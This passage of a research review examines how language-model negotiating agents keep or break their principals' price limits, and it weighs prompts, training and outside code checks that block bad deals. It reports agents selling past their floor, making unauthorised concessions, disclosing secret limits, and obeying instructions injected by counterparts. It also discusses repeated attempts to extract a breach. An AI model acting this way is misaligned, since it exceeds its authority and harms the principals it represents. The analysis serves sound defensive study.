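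Weak effort is harder still to detect. Researchers can calculate that a model won 30% of the surplus because they set both reservation values. The owner who sells at $450 never learns whether Buyer A had $550 or $450 to spend, and so can't tell whether the price was poor or the best possible. A firm can compare two models' average prices over hundreds of similar deals, as it would with two salespeople, but it can't tell from a single deal that the model gave up too early.

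## Prompting and training models to hold a limit

The easiest response to a negotiator that breaks or reveals its limit is to write better instructions. If that fails, a firm can let the model reason for longer, or a developer can train it to bargain differently. All of these remedies still rely on the model to respect the limit at every turn. Their failures also give some of the best clues to why models break limits.

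### Writing the check into the prompt

Bergemann and colleagues gave their models unusually detailed instructions about the limit. Their prompt defines the limit and the formula for utility, and forbids any deal with negative utility. For each decision, the model must identify the price on the table, recall the limit, calculate the utility, and then decide. The section on commands repeats this requirement with patterns in which the model calculates the utility before each offer or acceptance.

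Every breach in their tournament happened despite this help, including GPT-4.1's sales below its floor in 11.5% of its no-deal cases against o3. All the models had the same prompt, so we can't tell from the tournament how many breaches the four steps prevented. But a model that carried out all four correctly could not have sold at a loss, so GPT-4.1 must have skipped a step or got one wrong in each of those sales. Reading the private reasoning at the start of its replies in those 23 sales would show whether it left out the subtraction or did it and sold anyway.

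### Checklists and loyalty instructions

Liu tested two longer sets of instructions on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same 1,435 scenarios as the plain prompt. One is his own checklist, which says that the model owes its principal the duties of a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act in another's interest. Before every action, the model must write answers in a private field to questions about loyalty, authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. It must also treat any instruction in the counterpart's messages as untrusted.

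The other set comes from PrincipalBench, Li and Shi's test of loyalty to a principal. It describes the counterpart as an adversarial stranger, forbids the model to reveal private facts or hint that they exist, and tells it to keep its public numbers strictly inside the limit. If the floor is $12,000, for example, the model should not accept $12,000 or call it acceptable.

| Share of scenarios (%) | Plain prompt | Liu's checklist | PrincipalBench instructions |
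|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful success | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| All deals | 59 | 55 | 26 |
| Deals past the limit | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Authority breaches | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Disclosure of the limit or another secret | 54 | 49 | 35 |
| Obeyed an injected instruction, where there was one | 57 | 20 | 10 |

The checklist had no significant effect on faithful success. It helped most against injected instructions, which one of its lines addresses directly. The true drop is probably smaller than the table suggests, because two further runs of the plain prompt gave 46% and 47% instead of 57%, but it is still large. Injected instructions appear in only one scenario in seven, so a 37-point drop affects only about 5% of all scenarios. A model that ignores the injected text can still leak its limit in the same negotiation.

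The check's position in the reply may also have weakened it. Liu's prompt doesn't specify where the model should add the new field, and a model that wrote the field last would have chosen its action before checking it.

The PrincipalBench instructions reduced every kind of breach in the table, but largely by preventing deals. Deals past the limit fell only from 4% to 3% of scenarios, while the total number of deals more than halved. Deals past the limit rose from roughly 7% to roughly 12% of all deals, based on rounded figures. The instructions don't seem to have made the model any better at judging a price. They did more to keep it within its authority, since authority breaches fell by a larger proportion than deals did.

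The wording probably caused some of the lost deals. In Liu's benchmark, counterparts often improve their offers when the model shares the right receipt or policy document, and a model told to say less when in doubt may share fewer of them. The wording also bans accepting a price equal to the limit, which Liu's mandates allow. Liu did not test either explanation.

Li and Shi found a similar trade-off. According to Liu's summary, when prompting or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) made models leak less, it also made them wrongly refuse more, and vice versa. A lower leak rate therefore means little without a count of wrongful refusals.

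Liu also wrote a preliminary step to prevent leaks. It gives the negotiator only the notes and documents needed for the task, so the model can't reveal the rest, but he reports no results for it. It would have hidden the health and bank details of Ethan, the patient with the hospital bill, but not his reservation value, because the negotiator needs that number and the step passes limits on unchanged.

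### More reasoning

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models without a reasoning stage, made nearly all the loss-making supply contracts, so more reasoning might help. Liang and Xu's test of reasoning effort can't show whether it does, because it used GPT-5.2, which made no loss-making deals. GPT-5.2's deal rate, the share of the best possible joint profit and the split of profit between buyer and seller did not change significantly across low, medium and high effort.

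*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compares models with and without reasoning in three negotiation games, which the models played against copies of themselves. In one game, two players in a sinking balloon must agree on which items to keep without exceeding a maximum weight. In the English version, reasoning raised Claude 4's score from 26.2 to 83.8 out of 100 and GPT-5's from 80.1 to 98.0.

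The score combines following the rules of the game with the quality of the agreement, so it doesn't show how often a player went over the weight limit. But the result suggests that reasoning helps when a model has to add up several numbers and compare the total with a cap, much as Liang and Xu's buyers and sellers did. It doesn't always help, since a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 2.3 in this game, against 40.9 for the ordinary version. Reasoning also raised GPT-5's costs across the three games by nearly 400%.

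There is less reason to expect extended reasoning to help when the limit is a single number. In Zhu and colleagues' consumer negotiations, the reasoning models o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did. A proper test would use a model that often breaks its limit and compare its rate of deals past the limit with reasoning on and off. Qwen3.5-0.8B would be a good candidate because it had the highest such rate in Liu's benchmark (26%), where it ran without extended reasoning.

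### Training by imitation

Bergemann and colleagues first trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with itself in their simulator, filtered the negotiations, and turned them into training examples. Each example contained a negotiation up to some point and DeepSeek-R1's next reply, which the Qwen model learned to reproduce.

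The models then negotiated against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. As a seller, the untrained 8B model sold below its floor in 32 of 800 no-deal cases (4%). After imitation training, it did so in three.

A general reluctance to sell explains little of this drop in bad sales. Where a deal was possible, the 8B seller's deal rate fell from 80% to 70% against GPT-4.1 and from 70% to 57% against o3-mini, while its bad sales fell by about nine-tenths. Imitation training therefore seems to have taught the model, at least to some extent, to tell bad prices from good ones. The examples also contained written reasoning before each action, so the model may have learned to check prices as well as to hold out for better ones.

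The 14B model had little to gain from training, because it had made only one bad sale in 800 no-deal cases beforehand. After imitation training it made two, and it failed to close far too many deals. As a seller against GPT-4.1, it closed 49% of the possible deals, down from 97%, although its share of the surplus in the deals it closed rose from 39% to 58%.

### Training by reward

Next came reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each Qwen model bargained against GPT-4.1 as buyer or seller, with eight attempts at each negotiation. Training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight and divided the difference by their standard deviation. The reward was

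R = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share,

where every component lies between 0 and 1. Consistency means that the model doesn't accept an offer worse than one it has already rejected, or propose terms worse than those the counterpart has already turned down. The surplus share is zero if there is no deal, and also if the deal is past the model's limit.

Suppose that the model sells the bicycle with a single limit of $420, that its commands work and that its offers are consistent. It then earns 1.5 points plus its share of the surplus:

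| Outcome | Surplus share | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to Buyer A at $520 | 0.77 | 2.27 |
| Sells to Buyer A at $450 | 0.23 | 1.73 |
| Sells to Buyer A at $410 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Walks away from Buyer A | 0 | 1.50 |
| Sells to Buyer B at $380 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Walks away from Buyer B | 0 | 1.50 |

With Buyer B, correctly walking away earns the same reward as selling below the floor, which is forbidden. If all eight attempts end in one of these two ways, every attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about its floor. With Buyer A, any sale above $420 earns more than walking away. Training can therefore teach the model to close deals but not to walk away. The consistency score doesn't help either, because a seller that refuses Buyer B's offers of $300 and $340 and then accepts $380 is perfectly consistent.

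The paper's formal model assigns a payoff of minus infinity to a deal past the limit, but the reward for such a deal is zero, no worse than for no deal. The zero requires a special rule, because for Buyer B the ordinary formula for the seller's share would give (380 − 420) / (380 − 420) = 1, the highest possible score.

The results for the models as sellers were:

| Model and measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
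|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: bad sales in 800 no-deal cases | 32 | 3 | 42 |
| 8B: possible deals closed with GPT-4.1 | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| 8B: surplus share in those deals | 33% | 61% | 32% |
| 14B: bad sales in 800 no-deal cases | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 14B: possible deals closed with GPT-4.1 | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| 14B: surplus share in those deals | 39% | 58% | 40% |

Reinforcement learning undid the 8B seller's gains from imitation training. Most of its bad sales were to o3-mini, a buyer not used in its training. In those negotiations it made 26 bad sales, a breach rate of 6.5%, compared with 16 (4%) for the untrained model and one after imitation training. The increase over the untrained model could be chance, but the increase since imitation training could not.

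### How much the reward explains

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the 8B model's relapse to the reward. This convincingly explains why training did nothing to discourage bad deals, but it doesn't fully explain why the 8B seller made them. Buyers were trained with the same reward, and the 8B buyer made no bad purchases in 800 no-deal cases after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller also kept to its floor. Its size may have protected it, but its training also changed less than 1% of its parameters, while the 8B model's training changed all of them.

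An appendix to the paper also casts doubt on its statement that reinforcement learning started from the imitation-trained models. It reports that the model learned to write valid commands during the first 20 steps, and that breaches then fell from over 30% to under 5%. A model that had been through imitation training should already have known the commands, and the 8B seller's breach rate after that training was 0.4%. An untrained model fits the description of the commands better, though even the untrained 8B seller broke its floor in only 4% of no-deal cases. The final models also ended within two points of the untrained ones on most measures. If reinforcement learning started from untrained models, there would be no relapse to explain. This discrepancy makes the starting point the least certain part of the experiment.

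Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals past the reservation value. Suppose the penalty took one point off the reward, and the model sold to Buyer B at $380 in one of eight attempts and walked away in the other seven. The sale would earn 0.5 and each walkaway 1.5, for an average of 1.375. The sale would be about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, so training would strongly discourage it. A penalty of 0.1 points would discourage it just as strongly here, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the penalty's size. The size would matter with Buyer A, where rewards also vary with the price.

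The penalty can teach the model only if at least one of the eight attempts ends in a bad sale. If the attempts are independent, a seller that makes a bad sale in 4% of no-deal cases would make at least one in about 28% of groups of eight. At the 0.4% rate after imitation training, this falls to about 3%. A penalty might therefore prevent a relapse like the 8B model's, but removing the last few breaches would take many more attempts. Bergemann and colleagues also suggest training models to keep to their limits before rewarding them for surplus, and using more than one opponent. They have not yet tested any of these changes.

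### Which causes have support

Having to do arithmetic is the best-supported cause of models breaking their limits. GPT-4o-mini kept to a limit stated as one number, but when it had to work the limit out, it made loss-making deals in about a third of cases. The balloon game suggests that reasoning helps with this kind of calculation. Liang and Xu describe all 138 of their loss-making deals as miscalculations of revenue or cost, but their labels record only which side lost money, so they don't show that the model miscalculated.

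Arithmetic can't explain GPT-4.1's sales to o3, which required one subtraction that the prompt spelled out.

There is also some evidence that models follow outdated limits. In Liu's benchmark, 13% of the agreements reached after the principal tightened the limit satisfied only the old one. The software that builds the prompt could replace the old limit instead of adding the new one below it, so that the model would see only the current limit. Liu didn't test this.

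There is little evidence that models forget their limits as a conversation grows. Liang and Xu suggest that each additional round adds another chance of failure, and they propose measuring error rates against the number of rounds. But in their own data, the weakest tier made nearly all the bad deals, though its negotiations averaged only 2.75 rounds, while the flagships averaged 3.25 rounds and made none.

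Time pressure doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When Liang and Xu removed the cost of delay from the prompt, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds in the conditions they compared, and weaker models still made more loss-making deals than stronger ones.

A learned tendency to seek agreement would explain why models sell below a limit they could easily check. The best evidence is the 8B seller, which became more willing to make bad sales after training with a reward that favoured deals. For commercial models this is still a conjecture. Bergemann and colleagues and Anthropic both suspect training for agreeableness or helpfulness, but neither varied that training to test this. A test would require two versions of one model that differ only in how strongly their training rewarded agreement, each bargaining as both buyer and seller in no-deal cases.

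## Whether a limit stated only in the prompt is reliable enough

Neither better instructions nor training has removed breaches altogether, but a firm can live with some breaches if they cost less than the delegation earns. The case for relying on a prompt mandate alone, with no outside check on the model's actions, rests on four premises:

1. The strongest models keep their limits in tests.
2. The tests resemble the negotiations that a firm would delegate.
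3. Breaches are rare and independent of one another.
4. A human delegate would do no better.

If a firm accepts the claims about tests, resemblance and independence, it can multiply the breach rate by its number of negotiations and budget for the expected number of breaches. The comparison with people is a separate argument, which could justify delegating to a model even if the losses were large, provided an employee would lose as much.

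### What a clean record proves

Seven of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested had no critical violations in 1,800 negotiations. This is good evidence that their breach rates are low, but it doesn't show that they are zero. If a model breaks its limit with probability *p* in each negotiation, its chance of getting through *n* negotiations without a breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

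(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

For 1,800 negotiations, the upper bound on the breach rate is 0.17%, so up to about 170 breaches in a firm's next 100,000 negotiations would be consistent with the test. The bicycle's owner loses at least $40 by selling to Buyer B. At $40 each, these breaches would cost about $6,700, or just under seven cents per negotiation.

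The no-deal cases are the harder test of a limit, and each model had only 600 of them. Zero breaches in 600 gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the breach rate. If all 100,000 of the firm's counterparts were like Buyer B, that would allow up to 500 breaches and $20,000 in losses. If only a third were, as in the test, the 0.5% would apply to about 33,000 negotiations, and the maximum would again be about 170 breaches. A firm rarely knows its share of no-deal cases, because a failed negotiation looks the same in its records whether a deal was impossible or the model bargained badly.

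The evidence is even thinner for difficult counterparts. Zhang and colleagues' program has six styles, which differ in how strongly it reacts to the tested model's behaviour and how honestly its language signals its position. Only one style combines hardball offers with pressuring language. If the no-deal cases were split equally among the six styles, each model faced the hardball style in 100 cases, and a model with no breaches in 100 cases could still have a breach rate of up to 3%.

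A limit stated only in the prompt may be far more reliable than 3/*n* suggests, because that figure is the highest breach rate consistent with the data. A firm can check this by running more tests. A run of 30,000 negotiations without a breach would lower the bound to 0.01% and would take only computing time. A firm that picks a model from the published results has less assurance, because some models show no breaches by luck. A model that breaks its limit once in 1,800 negotiations on average has a 37% chance of showing no breaches in a test of that length, so the two models with a single violation may be no worse than the seven with none.

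In Liang and Xu's experiments, for example, Qwen3-Max took no losses in 240 negotiations with copies of itself, a result compatible with any loss rate up to about 1.25%. It later took losses in about 0.6% of its sales to other companies' flagship models, which is consistent with the earlier result.

How much such rates matter depends on the size of the loss. At the 0.17% bound, the cost would be at most:

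| Loss from one breach | Average cost per negotiation | Cost over 100,000 negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| $40 (the bicycle sold to Buyer B at $380) | $0.07 | $6,700 |
| $450 (one seller's loss in Liang and Xu's supply contracts) | $0.75 | $75,000 |
| $10,000 | $16.67 | $1.7 million |

The most a seller can normally lose is the value of the goods, by giving them away. For the bicycle that is $420, and even if every breach were that bad, the average loss would be at most 70 cents per negotiation. A buyer's overspending has no such maximum. A clean test record is therefore a much better reason to trust a model that sells cheap goods than one that buys from a large account.

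### Tests and real negotiations

All of this assumes that real negotiations are like the test, in which two sides bargain over a single price and one of them is a program. Liang and Xu's contracts have two terms, but their prompts supply the figures and formulas, and the talks were short. They describe their study as an audit of how well models execute a strategy, not whether models can work out the situation from raw information. A purchasing model at work may have to find its costs in an out-of-date database.

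On the other hand, the tests are harsher than ordinary business in some ways, because a large share of cases allow no deal and Liu's counterpart exploits every disclosed limit. A firm can also make its own use more like the tests by negotiating over one price and calculating the limit before writing it into the prompt. A study by Chen and Huang (2026), cited by Liang and Xu, supports this approach. Its language-model suppliers bargained with human retailers much as people do, but behaved stably only after someone specified their reservation profit.

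Field evidence would be better than any of these arguments, and two of Anthropic's experiments come closest to providing it. In Project Deal, the interviews behind the owners' instructions lasted less than ten minutes and covered negotiating style as well as prices. Anthropic had the sellers' minimum prices, because it calculated how much of the gap between asking price and minimum the agents captured. But its account doesn't say how many sales, if any, went below the minimum. Even if none did, a lot of doubt would remain. The upper bound on the rate of such sales would be 1.6% from the 186 deals in the real market, or 0.4% from all 782 deals in the four parallel markets.

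Anthropic reports that one owner asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent talked that way. Other owners asked for hard bargaining, which made no measurable difference. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews, and buyers who asked for it paid no less than other buyers. Anthropic doubts that poor instruction-following explains this. An instruction to bargain hard contains no threshold, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents keep to price limits.

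Two of the published exchanges involve a spending limit. One owner let her agent buy a single item for under $5 as a present for itself. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned the $5 limit in the same message. The cowboy agent announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle, then bought one for $65 from a seller who had asked for $75. Both agents stayed within their limits, and neither seller took advantage of knowing them. Two anecdotes chosen for their charm can't show how often agents keep or reveal their limits, but they match Liu's finding that models state limits more often than they break them.

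Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, and a Claude agent traded on each person's behalf after a chat of about five minutes. The employees also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each ranking with the agent's estimate of that person's preferences. The two agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

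Anthropic calls the Project Swap result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and concludes that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. It also re-ran the markets dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the agents' instructions did. Anthropic mentions no price limits in its summary, so Project Swap adds no data on breach rates.

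The benchmarks skip the step of finding out the owner's limit, because their prompts always contain the right one. A bicycle's owner might say "$420, I suppose" in a five-minute interview, but $480 after looking up what similar bicycles sell for. A model that never goes below $420 could then still make a sale that the owner regrets. In Project Deal, where agents couldn't consult their owners, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

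Neither market was hostile. Anthropic says it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial, and it warns that manipulation could become a problem once companies have money at stake. The median item sold for $12, and the traders were colleagues. The results reasonably support letting a model sell household items to people who know the owner. A firm that negotiates several terms at once when buying industrial parts would need its own trial.

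### A counterpart that tries again

A counterpart that can come back needs to succeed only once. If a model sells below its floor in a share *p* of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such sale in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. GPT-4.1 sold below its floor to o3 in 11.5% of no-deal cases. Over ten attempts at that rate, the chance is

1 − 0.885¹⁰ ≈ 0.71.

Across the plausible range of 8% to 17% for that rate, the result runs from 57% to 84%. Much lower rates also add up when attempts are cheap:

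| Breach rate per attempt | Chance of a breach in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (GPT-4.1 selling to o3) | 71% | Almost certain | 6 |
| 0.5% (bound from 600 clean cases) | 5% | 39% | 139 |
| 0.17% (bound from 1,800 clean cases) | 2% | 15% | 416 |

Nobody would haggle 416 times for $40 off a bicycle, but a program could hold that many conversations in an afternoon.

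The attempts may not be independent, however. Bergemann and colleagues had each pair of models negotiate only once over each listing, so the 11.5% could mean either that o3 had roughly a one-in-nine chance on every listing, or that GPT-4.1 would always give way on about one listing in nine and never on the rest. In the second case, a buyer who tried ten times for the same bicycle would succeed 11.5% of the time rather than 71%, and would do better to approach ten different sellers. Running each listing several times would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

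Dependence between breaches can also work against the firm. A counterpart who finds a message that gets the model to break its limit can send it again, and so can anyone who hears about it, because every copy of the model has the same weakness. If breaches were independent, a firm expecting 170 a year would usually see between about 140 and 200. If they depend on a trick shared on a forum, the firm might see none for ten months and then 170 in a day. A large firm may not care, but a small one could run out of stock or cash before anyone noticed.

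The best reply is that most counterparts don't behave like this. A supplier that trades under its own name and hopes for next year's contract has little to gain from opening a hundred conversations about the same order. The firm can also include records of earlier talks with that supplier in the prompt. Without them, the model treats the supplier's tenth approach as its first, whereas a human negotiator would recognise the supplier.

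A firm can fairly safely treat breaches as rare and independent when it chooses its counterparts and knows who they are, but not when it deals with an anonymous public. With the public, the average breach rate matters less than the rate against the most persistent buyer and the number of attempts that buyer can make.

### What a human delegate would do

People make bad deals too, so any delegate, human or model, may sometimes exceed its limit. A fair comparison would give people and models the same written limit and the same counterparts, in cases where no deal within the limit is possible, and count how often each agrees to a deal anyway. The human experiments in Liang and Xu's literature review don't include that count. According to the review, Davis and Hyndman (2021) found that people bargaining with private information usually reached agreement without much delay, and a later study found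 the same in procurement and assembly. Other experiments looked at disclosure, fairness and the rules of the exchange. Together, the experiments suggest that people bargain efficiently when a deal is possible, but they don't show how often people walk away when one isn't.

The direct comparisons of models and people that Liang and Xu cite lean slightly against the models. Kirshner and colleagues (2026) found language models more inclined to agree than people, which raises efficiency when a good deal exists. The same inclination could lead to a breach when no good deal exists, though this is an inference, not their result. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that in simpler decisions models show human biases, often more strongly than human managers do.

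Other research has found weaknesses in human negotiators. Bergemann and colleagues cite Thompson and Hrebec (1996), who found that negotiators routinely miss agreements that would suit both sides better, and Green and Plunkett (2022), whose software agents, trained on past eBay negotiations, did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. Those agents were not language models, and both results concern how good a deal negotiators get, not whether they keep to a limit. None of this research shows whether a person would break a written $420 floor more often than GPT-5.5 would.

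A model and a salesperson with the same breach rate would not be equally safe. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistake, whereas mistakes vary among salespeople. A salesperson who sells below the floor and is corrected by a manager will probably not do it again, but the model will keep doing it at the same rate unless somebody changes its prompt. Employees also seldom work from a written instruction alone, because many firms have approval rules and spending caps. Comparing a model that has only a prompt with a person who has only a memo therefore favors the model, since few firms would give a person a large budget on those terms.

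For many small contracts, though, the comparison with people doesn't matter. Liang and Xu note that automation can extend bargaining to suppliers a firm can't afford to negotiate with individually. Otherwise, the firm pays whatever the supplier quotes. If a model saved $5 on the average contract and breaches cost at most 75 cents, the firm would gain even if a person could have done better.

### Where the researchers draw the line

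Liang and Xu conclude that automated profit checks are necessary below a capability threshold and that lighter monitoring is enough above it. Their weakest tier of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of deals, the middle tier in 0.6% and the flagships in none. The gap between the weakest tier and the other two is far too large to be chance, and a firm that uses a small, cheap model to negotiate contracts should use automated profit checks.

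The data don't show whether the flagships are safer than the middle tier. The 0.6% is four bad deals, all by one model. If the two tiers had the same true rate, all four would fall in a single tier about one time in eight. The threshold can also change. Bergemann and colleagues counted GPT-4.1 among their frontier models in April 2026, and it still sold below its floor when it faced o3. Liang and Xu expect results for particular models to change as companies update them, so a firm that relies on being above the threshold has to repeat the test after each update. The models it negotiates against will also improve without notice.

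Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, is more cautious. In *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, he advises consumers to use such agents "with extra caution", and perhaps only to search for information. When asked whether he would let one negotiate his next car purchase, he replied, "Not at all." The article gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to $900.

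Pei was speaking in June 2025, and several newer models have since kept to a single price limit without a breach, so his advice now looks too strict for small purchases. Even for a car, a buyer may lose more from an agent that bargains poorly within its limit than from breaches. At the 0.17% bound on the breach rate, a $3,000 overspend would cost buyers $5 on average. According to Stanford HAI, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match, or about $540 on a $26,995 Camry. Weaker selling agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

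Liu's objection applies to strong models as well as weak ones. He argues that an agreement doesn't prove the agent represented its principal faithfully, and nearly half of the agreements in his benchmark broke a duty. Agreement is still some evidence of success, since for 16 of his 17 models a negotiation that ended in a deal was more likely to be a full success than one that didn't. But the flagships' clean records don't cover unapproved concessions or disclosed limits. Until someone measures how often frontier commercial models concede without approval, a firm that cares about its ask-first band has no figure comparable to the 0.17% to rely on.

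The principal's satisfaction is no better as evidence. Participants in Project Deal rated the deals made by the stronger and weaker models almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, means fair, although the weaker model had got them worse prices. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

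A firm that relies on the prompt alone therefore has to read complete conversations, and it can use the rule of three to work out how many. If an employee reads 300 randomly chosen logs and finds no disclosed limits or unapproved concessions, the true rate could still be 1%. To match the 0.17% from the price tests, the employee would have to read 1,800 logs without finding either, and repeat the check when the model changes.

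## Enforcing limits outside the model

A firm can avoid much of this log-reading by letting ordinary software apply the limits. This outside check is a program that runs between the model and the counterpart. The model submits each binding action in a fixed format, and the program compares the action with the mandate before it takes effect. The model can still misread an offer, get a subtraction wrong or give in to a persistent buyer, but the program blocks any resulting sale that breaks the mandate.

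### The check, step by step

For a seller with a floor and an authority limit, the check needs only a few lines:

```
check(action, mandate, approvals):
    if action commits the owner to nothing:
        result = PASS
    else if any term of the action has no known value:
        result = HOLD
    else:
        net = price - cost to the owner of every other term
        if net < mandate.floor:
            result = BLOCK
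        else if net < mandate.authority and no approval covers action:
            result = HOLD
        else:
            result = PASS
    log the action, the mandate in force and the result
    return result
```

PASS sends the action to the counterpart. HOLD puts it to the owner, and the model can meanwhile tell the buyer that it needs to confirm. BLOCK returns the action to the model with an error, so that it can choose another. With the bicycle's $420 floor and $500 authority limit, the results are:

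| Action the model submits | Net value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept $510, buyer collects | $510 | Pass |
| Accept $450, buyer collects | $450 | Hold for the owner's approval |
| Offer to sell at $410 | $410 | Block |
| Accept $380 from Buyer B | $380 | Block |
| Accept $430 with free delivery, which costs the owner $25 | $405 | Block |
| Accept $515 with the same free delivery | $490 | Hold for the owner's approval |
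| Accept $500 and include the owner's old helmet | Unknown | Hold until the owner values the helmet |

The two sales with free delivery show why the program has to calculate a net value. A check on the price alone would treat the $430 sale as $10 above the floor, when its net value is $15 below, and it would pass the $515 sale without asking anyone.

The program has to reread the mandate before each action, because the owner may have changed it. It also has to keep track of offers that are still open. Suppose the owner approves an offer to sell at $450 on Monday and raises the floor to $470 on Tuesday. If the buyer accepts on Wednesday, the sale goes through without further action by the model, so the program has nothing left to check. The program therefore has to withdraw the offer on Tuesday, when the limit changes.

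An approval should cover one price and one set of terms, and it should expire. The program, rather than the model, should write the approval request, using the offer that the buyer submitted. This would prevent requests for amounts that nobody had offered, which gpt-oss-20b often made in Liu's benchmark.

This rule is simple enough to test completely, unlike a mandate in a prompt. A programmer can run it on every whole-dollar price from $0 to $1,000 and confirm that nothing below $420 passes. Persistence also stops helping, because a working check rejects a price below $420 no matter how many times someone tries. But if the program has a flaw, the same exploit will work every time until someone fixes it.

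The benchmarks already contain most of the code needed to enforce limits, but they run it too late to prevent violations. If Bergemann and colleagues' simulator had checked each side's utility before letting an acceptance take effect, it would have blocked all 55 sales below a seller's floor in their no-deal cases. Zhang and colleagues also identify critical violations by fixed rules, and software can use the same rules to block a forbidden offer before it is sent.

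Liang and Xu recommend that the program respond the same way whether the model miscalculated, skipped the comparison or ignored the rule, so it doesn't need to identify which happened.

### A code guard tested on one model

In the most direct test of an outside check, Liu added a "code guard" on binding steps to Qwen3.5-9B and ran it on the same scenarios as the plain prompt.

| Share of scenarios (%) | Plain prompt | With the code guard |
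|---|---|---|
| All deals | 59 | 54 |
| Deals past the limit | 4 | 0 |
| Authority breaches | 12 | 2 |
| Disclosure of the limit or another secret | 54 | 57 |
| Obeyed an injected instruction, where there was one | 57 | 35 |
| Faithful success | 30 | 33 |

The guard eliminated deals past the limit and nearly all unauthorised agreements, the two kinds of breach it was built to stop. It blocked deals past the limit even in scenarios where the principal tightened the limit partway through, so it evidently used the current limit. The two kinds of breach had affected up to 16% of scenarios, but the deal rate fell by only five percentage points. Many of the negotiations that would have ended in a breach probably ended in a permitted deal instead, after the model had asked for approval. The model's average share of the available surplus rose slightly, from 0.13 to 0.16.

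Faithful success, however, rose by only three points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.095; 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 5.8 points). Disclosure accounts for most of the shortfall. With the guard, the model still revealed a secret in 57% of scenarios, so it could succeed in at most 43%. It succeeded in 33%, or about 77% of the scenarios without disclosure. Under the plain prompt, it succeeded in 30% of all scenarios, or about 65% of the 46% without disclosure. These shares come from rounded figures, but they suggest that the guard helped considerably when the model revealed no secrets.

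The guard does not inspect messages, so it could not prevent disclosure. The increase from 54% to 57% may be due to chance. Blocked actions may also have made some conversations longer and given the model more opportunities to talk, but Liu did not test this. As with the checklist, obedience to injected instructions probably fell less than the table suggests. The remaining cases are presumably mostly leaked identity details, because the guard stops unauthorised acceptances.

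That test used one small model, and a stronger one would commit fewer breaches for a guard to remove. Few other tests report numbers. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) placed a checking program between two copies of a model that were dividing 100 units each of two goods. Each copy valued a different good twice as highly as the other good, so the best division was worth 400 points in total and an even split only 300. The program returned to its sender any message that broke the rules of the exchange, such as one that referred to a deadline that had already passed. It forwarded suspicious messages with a flag and logged everything.

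They ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models. The average share of the 400 points barely changed with the program on (from 0.758 to 0.782 for the smaller model and from 0.835 to 0.828 for the larger). They emphasise that results became less variable. The standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for the smaller model, which is unlikely to be chance, but the larger model's change from 0.066 to 0.058 easily could be. More importantly for a principal, the program checked the form and order of messages but not the value of a deal. One of its checks also flags any offer that is worse for the sender than their previous one, which in a negotiation over a single price includes every ordinary concession.

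### Software that sets the prices

An outside check lets the model choose every offer and blocks those that break its limits. Alternatively, software can choose the offers and leave only the wording to the model. He, Chen and colleagues took this approach before today's language models, in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), with systems that bargained over second-hand listings. According to Bergemann and colleagues, a dialogue manager picked each action and a separate module wrote the sentence. They add that such systems used templates or tied the text closely to the chosen action, which made the language less flexible.

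Language models removed that drawback. Xia and colleagues, who built the benchmark on Amazon price histories, also proposed a buyer in which a program sets the offers and a language model writes the messages. FishBargain, the haggling system for sellers on Xianyu, similarly uses separate steps to extract the price from the buyer's message, plan the reply and write it.

For the bicycle, the software might set the next price at $510 and instruct the model only to offer the bicycle at that price. The model doesn't need the $420 floor and can't reveal a number it hasn't received. Liu's published prompts include a similar one for the hospital in the case of Ethan's bill. It contains a script with an offer of $4,950, forbids any dollar amount that isn't in the script, and omits the lowest amount the hospital would accept. The counterpart's messages in his reported tests came from templates, so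 there is no figure for how closely a model follows such a script. A program could still enforce the rule about amounts, in the bicycle's case by searching the draft for any price other than $510.

The drawback is that somebody has to write a good pricing rule. A simple formula did well in Zhang and colleagues' test, which involved only price. In Liu's scenarios, where receipts and policy documents matter, the fixed-concession programs never shared evidence or asked for a supervisor, and they rarely succeeded. His careful program, which did both, outscored every model. A fixed formula also lets an observant buyer work out the floor from a few offers, so the pricing rule has to be less regular.

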